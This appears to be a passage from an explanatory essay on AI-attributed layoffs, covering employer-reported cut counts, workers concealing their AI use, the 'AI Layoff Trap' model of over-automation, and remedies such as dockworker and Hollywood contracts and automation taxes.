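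Demand for freelance support staff has not collapsed either. People use AI for customer service and technical support, which made up 6.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled. Yet the share of Upwork postings for this work rose slightly, from about 1.1 per cent in early 2025 to 1.2 per cent in early 2026.

Individual closures are hard to interpret. In February 2026 the clothing company H&M announced it would lay off 181 workers at a customer service centre in Chicago. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, include the layoffs among cuts that coincided with the spread of AI, but point out that H&M did not mention AI in the announcement. None of these figures cover a call centre's move from AI-suggested replies to AI-handled cases, which a test of the ratchet would require.

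### What counts as an AI layoff?

The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) describes the count as "not an independent measure of what drove each cut".

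The table combines the totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, with Challenger's AI figures as reported by Human Resources Director and 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The August to October row comes from subtracting the others.

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October | about 140,000 | about 8,700 | 6% |
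| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers blamed AI for 2.6 times as many job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Total cuts fell by 41 per cent, but the government, which had announced nearly 300,000 cuts by that point in 2025, accounted for more than half of that fall. The lower total is therefore little comfort to workers in private companies that use AI, and technology companies announced 16 per cent more cuts than the year before.

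The monthly figures for AI job cuts vary too much to reflect changes in what software can do. The November figure was 16 times the October one. A few large announcements can explain such a jump, and some of the announced cuts may be years away. Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker, announced in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

Employers also have reasons to give a misleading answer. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Another may leave AI out to avoid alarming its staff or customers. The count could therefore be too high or too low. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that there was a story about AI replacing workers en masse, but "we are not seeing that in the labor data".

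An employer that honestly attributes layoffs to AI may mean that the software already does the work, that it expects the software to do so later, or that it wants to spend the money on AI. Oracle began layoffs in March 2026 that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees, while increasing its spending on AI data centres. Broady and colleagues cite a remark in one of Challenger's reports that even if AI is not replacing individual technology jobs, it is taking the funding for them.

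If Oracle cut a job to pay for a data centre, and no software does the work, the company might need to fill the job again once its spending falls. It has less reason to rehire if software does the work. We can't tell which cuts are likely to last from a count that puts both kinds under "AI".

Occupations that AI can help with have not generally shrunk, at least in the early years. Broady and colleagues identified these occupations from records of how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and found that employment and wages in them grew overall between 2019 and 2024. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and an average over many occupations can hide large losses in a few.

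Layoff counts also leave out the jobs that employers never fill. In the New York Fed's survey, nearly four times as many AI-using service firms had slowed their hiring because of AI as had laid people off. But the wider job market makes slow hiring hard to interpret. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4 per cent. An employer that leaves a job unfilled in such a month may be doing so because of AI, weak orders or both.

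### Cuts made before the software is ready

Some employers are clearly planning cuts around what they expect AI to do. Procter & Gamble's 2030 target must rest partly on forecasts, because the company cannot have tested systems it has yet to install. Andy Challenger, of the firm that compiles the layoff figures, said the companies citing AI in November included insurers and consumer goods makers and were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

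A plan of this kind can be reasonable. A company that expects to need a quarter fewer people in four years can leave vacancies empty as people resign, and start hiring again if the AI does less than expected. Dismissing people immediately based on a forecast is riskier, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia found when its voice bot did less than the bank had expected. We can't tell from announcements how many AI-attributed cuts fall into each group, because companies rarely publish any tests they based the decision on.

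Cutting jobs before the software arrives can make automation more attractive. Suppose an office has ten clerks who each cost $60,000 a year. Three leave, and the office doesn't replace them because it expects software to take over their work. The software is late, so the other seven cover the work in overtime, which costs $90,000 a year for each missing clerk. If the software then goes on sale at $75,000 a year for each clerk's work, the office would buy it because it is cheaper than the overtime, though it would have turned it down if it still had all ten clerks.

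The early cut has made the later automation profitable only if the office can't easily hire three clerks again at $60,000. Trouble hiring would be more likely if other employers had also stopped taking on beginners.

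## What happens when people expect further cuts?

Workers who expect a second round of automation may hide how much of their job a machine could do, which would slow the cuts. Employers who expect it may hurry to cut jobs before their competitors do.

### The older ratchet effect

The term "ratchet effect" already had another meaning in the economics of incentives. It comes from research on Soviet factories, where planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so managers avoided beating the target by much. Weitzman (1980) analysed the problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*.

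Suppose a clerk can process 80 bills a day easily, or 100 with extra effort that the clerk would pay $8 a day to avoid. The firm sets a target of 80 bills a day, adds $1 to the clerk's pay for each bill above it, and deducts $1 for each bill below it. Next year's target will equal this year's daily output. The clerk plans to leave after two years.

| Bills a day in year 1 | Gain in year 1 | Target in year 2 | Gain in year 2, at 100 bills a day | Total |
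|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20 bonus − $8 effort = $12 | 100 | no bonus − $8 effort = −$8 | $4 |
| 80 | $0 | 80 | $20 bonus − $8 effort = $12 | $12 |

The clerk does better by working more slowly in the first year, even though the firm pays for every extra bill. If the firm could promise to keep the target at 80, the clerk would process 100 bills a day in both years and gain $24. The firm would also benefit, as long as each extra bill was worth more than $1 to it.

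Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied what happens when nobody would believe an employer's promise not to use what it learns about a worker's ability. Once the employer learns that a worker can do more, it will use that information. A worker who foresees this hides the ability unless the reward for revealing it is large enough to cover the later loss.

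Factory workers had been holding back output for decades. *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (Mathewson, 1931) collects examples from American workplaces without unions, where workers feared that managers would cut the rate per piece, or that they would finish the work and lose their jobs. *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (Roy, 1952) describes Roy's time as a drill operator in 1944 and 1945. On well-paid jobs, the operators stopped when they had earned about $1.25 an hour, because they expected managers to re-time the job and cut the rate if they earned more.

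AI gives workers more reason to hide how they work, because a record of it can now help train a replacement. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models a firm that trains AI on whatever its workers reveal in the first of two periods. The AI lets the firm produce something even if a post stays empty, so workers have less bargaining power in the second period and earn less. Workers who foresee this withhold some of their knowledge. The firm then gets less output in the first period and a worse AI in the second, and under some conditions everyone ends up worse off than without AI.

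*The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment in which half the participants watched a video explaining that records of their work could train AI. In a later version with 971 participants, 41 per cent of this group turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25 per cent of those whose video left out the point about training.

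Many of the participants earn extra money by answering surveys, so they were making a real choice about their own work. But survey answers are easier to withhold than years of emails and recorded calls. In the 2025 draft, people who had useful work information in private messages or AI chats were only about 6 per cent less willing to share it with their employer after the video.

### Why do workers hide their use of AI?

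A worker who has found a way to do half the job with AI might keep quiet about it for the same reason as Roy's drill operators. The table shows results from three surveys on whether workers hide their AI use: one by the software company Ivanti, reported in EMARKETER's *AI at work*; one for Slingshot, reported in BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears*; and one by Laserfiche, reported in Security Magazine's *49% of Americans Hide AI Use from Employers* (2025).

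| Survey | Workers who hide AI use | Some of the reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanti | 32% | A secret advantage (36%), fear of more work (30%), fear of job cuts (30%) |
| Slingshot | 45% | Fear for their job (24%) |
| Laserfiche | 49% | Fear of seeming lazy (16%), of breaking company policy (16%) or of seeming to take risks (15%) |

Fear of job cuts is a common reason for hiding AI use, but not the main one. In the Ivanti survey, 30 per cent of the 32 per cent who hide their AI use gave this reason, which is at most about one worker in ten. Just as many feared that their boss would give them more work, which is almost exactly the older ratchet effect. In the Slingshot survey, employers assumed that 47 per cent of employees feared job cuts, but 24 per cent did.

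Some of these workers aren't trying to hide their AI use. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that older workers in the Slingshot survey mostly hadn't mentioned AI because they saw no need to. Atlassian, another software company, found in 2026 that nearly 80 per cent of American knowledge workers were open about using it. But people who hide AI use from their colleagues may also hide it from researchers. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people reported up to 40 per cent less AI use for themselves than for others.

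Much of the secrecy about using AI comes from worry about reputation, and that worry is justified. Atlassian showed 961 workers the same email and told some of them that its writer had used AI. Those workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for an important project. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them using it, even though their performance suffered. Workers acting as evaluators penalised someone slightly more for accepting three AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

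*Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers in which half said they were resisting new AI tools and 45 per cent gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back. Resisting may protect them less than they hope, since Gallup found that people who used AI at least monthly seemed less likely to lose their jobs than those who did not, although the users may have been harder to replace for other reasons.

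Fear of layoffs can even speed up automation. ResumeBuilder surveyed 1,000 American workers who were worried about layoffs, and 61 per cent had used AI to take on a coworker's tasks. According to 4 Corner Resources, the share was 74 per cent at companies that had laid people off in the past year and 35 per cent where layoffs seemed unlikely. The survey left out workers who felt secure, so it doesn't measure how common this is overall. But a worker who uses AI to take over a colleague's tasks shows the employer that one person can do two jobs, which is the opposite of what Roy's drill operators did.

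### Why might employers cut more than they want to?

*The AI Layoff Trap* models employers who cut jobs even though they know they will lose customers as a result. Suppose ten identical firms sell to the people they employ. A task costs $100 when a person does it and $40 when AI does it. A worker who loses that $100 would have spent $80 of it on the ten firms' products, split evenly.

A firm that automates the task saves $60 and loses $8 in sales, a gain of $52. Its rivals lose another $72 in sales between them. If all ten firms automate the task, each saves $60 and loses $80 in sales, leaving it $20 worse off than if none had automated. But a firm that held back alone would save nothing and still lose $72 because of the others' cuts. An agreement to hold back would fail unless someone could enforce it, because every firm gains by breaking it.

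The outcome depends heavily on how much of the displaced workers' income is replaced. If new jobs or benefits replace half of it, the lost sales fall from $80 to $40, and each firm gains $20 when all ten automate.

Firms may still automate too much if each further task is harder to automate. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the work starts at nothing and rises by $1 per task with each percentage point of tasks that a firm automates. If each automated task saves the firm $60 and reduces sales by $40 across the ten firms, the firm itself loses only $4 in sales. It therefore automates until the cost of fitting AI into one more task reaches $56, at 56 per cent of its tasks. The ten firms' combined profit would be highest at 20 per cent.

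In the model, better AI makes the problem worse. If AI also produces more than a person does, each firm automates further to win customers from its rivals, but because they all do this, none gains market share. Fear of rivals can have a similar effect before anyone knows whether the technology works. Unpopular Front compares the model to the economist James Crotty's idea of "coerced" investment, in which a firm buys a technology it doubts because it fears what might happen if its competitors buy it first.

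The model has one industry, one period and identical firms, and leaves out several things that could weaken the trap. *The AI Layoff Trap* argues that adding more industries would worsen it, because layoffs in each would reduce spending in the others. Owners also spend some of the wages they save, but to make up for the lost sales, they would have to spend two-thirds of those savings on the industry's products in the $40 example and more than the full amount in the $80 one.

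Falling prices could also act as a brake, since they lead people to buy more. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* raises this objection to the research firm Citrini's similar scenario of AI-driven collapse. *The AI Layoff Trap* does allow prices to fall, but it measures losses in money and acknowledges that this understates what customers gain when AI produces more goods.

The model also has no central bank. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) agree that AI could reduce spending by shifting income away from workers, but find that lower interest rates could turn the slump into a boom. In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) add that a central bank cannot aim its help at the industries AI affects. Lower interest rates might therefore restore total spending without restoring the jobs lost to AI.

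*The AI Layoff Trap* proposes testing its theory by looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, which would be a sign of the trap because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Displacement has not been large or fast enough for this test, and the paper describes its contribution as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". Because its model covers only one period, the paper also cannot show that a first round of cuts leads to a second. It does explain why an employer might keep cutting even when further cuts would hurt the whole industry.

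### Can a machine displace workers without being used?

In Gans's *Replaceable but Employed*, the existence of a machine can make automation more likely. People in this model value producing something useful and also value the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do the task takes away some of that second value, even if nobody ever uses it.

Suppose an accounts clerk could earn $58,000 in a dull job elsewhere but accepts $50,000 because this job feels important. A machine that costs $55,000 a year to supply is more expensive than the clerk. But if the clerk learns that a machine could do the work and stops feeling needed, the firm has to pay $58,000 to keep the clerk, which makes the machine the cheaper option even though it hasn't improved.

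The machine's developer can charge the firm up to $58,000, for a profit of $3,000. At that price, the firm pays $8,000 more than it used to for the same work, so the invention is profitable for the developer even though the two companies together are $5,000 worse off. Gans finds that this can steer developers towards automating more meaningful, lower-paid work.

Existing pay agreements can shift some of the loss onto workers. If a contract already pays the clerk $54,000, which is $4,000 more than the firm needed to offer, the firm has to add only $4,000 to keep the clerk, who bears the other half of the $8,000 loss.

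Brookings describes experiments with 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people, in which people found a task less meaningful and put in less effort when they thought AI had done the creative part. But the effect Gans describes requires only that a machine could do the work and that people then demand higher pay.

Other research suggests wages may move the other way. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* presents a model in which the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining position, so wages rise less. Recent American data fit this better. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment company Apollo found slower wage growth but no change in employment in occupations exposed to AI, with exposure measured by how people use Claude. If workers accept less pay because they fear replacement, employers have less reason to replace them.

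Even if Gans is right about wages, the effect would also reach employers that had not automated. Accounts clerks who hear that software can do their job may feel less needed even at firms that never bought it.

### What has stopped or slowed further cuts?

Unions have mostly tried to limit cuts through contracts, while economists have proposed taxes. The table summarises what each measure preserves.

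| Measure | What it preserves | For whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks agreement, 1960 | Employment and a minimum income | Fully registered dockers | Until 1966, then renewed in part until 1971 |
| East Coast ports contract, 2025 | Jobs that full automation would remove | Union dockers | Until September 2030 |
| Hollywood writers' contract, 2023 | Pay and credit | Writers whom studios hire | Until May 2026 |
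| Automation tax | Nothing yet | Potentially workers in every taxed industry | As long as the tax lasts |

By 1960, dockers on the American West Coast had rules that limited the size of loads and often required more men than a job needed. Their union gave up many of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. In return, employers promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of new methods. They also paid $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed weekly pay. Trade grew so much that nobody needed the pay guarantee during the first agreement.

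A promise like this would have persuaded the clerk to process 100 bills a day. The dockers could let employers see how little labour the work needed without losing their jobs. An employer could offer a similar promise to people who hide their use of AI. Suppose a clerk has found a way to do half the job with software, but thinks revealing it would bring a 50% chance of a layoff, which would cost the clerk $40,000. The clerk would want at least $20,000 to reveal it. If the firm promises to cut posts only as people leave, the clerk loses little by speaking up, and the firm still gets its savings, but later.

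The promise protected the dockers but let employers eliminate their posts as they left. If 5 per cent of workers leave each year and the employer replaces none of them, 100 posts become 60 after ten years and 36 after 20. Dockers without full registration did not get the same protection, and young people who might have joined later had no say. The agreement did not settle the matter permanently. In 1971 the dockers began a long strike, partly over who would handle containers, and in 2008 their union accepted the employers' right to automate terminals.

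Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have also sought rules that preserve posts, much like the crew-size rules for trains and aircraft. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union won a six-year contract, which members approved in February 2025. It continues an earlier ban on fully automated terminals but allows employers to introduce new partly automated equipment once the two sides agree on staffing. According to reports of the deal, terminals that add partly automated cranes would also have to add workers. Employers can ask for full automation again in 2030, when the technology will probably be better and cheaper.

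Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on AI that mainly protect their pay. Studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or require writers to use AI. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated draft must disclose that AI produced it, and can't use the draft as a reason to pay the lower fee for a rewrite. Translators who correct machine drafts, by contrast, usually earn less per word than for translating from scratch.

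The AI terms do not require studios to make more programmes. The western branch of the writers' union counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before. That period included the strike and a fall in the number of new series. Separate terms in the 2023 contract set a minimum number of writers for many television series, and these probably protect jobs more directly than the AI terms do. All these terms came up for renegotiation when the contract ended in May 2026.

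The 2023 contract also left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. Cullen and colleagues' model suggests that writers should bargain over this together. When workers have similar knowledge, a firm needs records from only some of them, so anyone who sells theirs weakens the others' position. In the extreme case, where one worker's records are as good as another's, workers who sell individually get none of the gains from AI. Yet when Cullen and colleagues asked workers, 70 per cent favoured individual rights to sell their data.

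A tax could restrain employers that have no union. *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes charging a firm for the sales that its automation costs other firms. In the example where displaced workers recover half their income, the tax would be $36 per automated task, and firms would automate 20 per cent of their tasks instead of 56. A tax on profits would not have this effect, because a firm that keeps only 70 per cent of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible. A universal basic income would support displaced workers but would not change what a firm gains by automating another task.

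Such a tax would be hard to apply. In an essay also called *The AI Layoff Trap*, John Kavanagh asks whether a spreadsheet macro or a better search tool would count as automation, and suggests profit-sharing, shorter working weeks and retraining instead. In the economic model, profit-sharing and retraining would help, but profit-sharing would not fully solve the problem. A tax in one country could also send the automated work abroad. If a government announced the tax a year ahead and exempted existing systems, employers would have a reason to automate sooner.

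Governments have done little to test robot taxes. In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called this the first robot tax, but it imposed no new charge on robots. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) find that the best robot tax would be temporary. It would fall to zero as workers who chose their occupations before automation retired, because younger workers could choose theirs knowing what machines can do.
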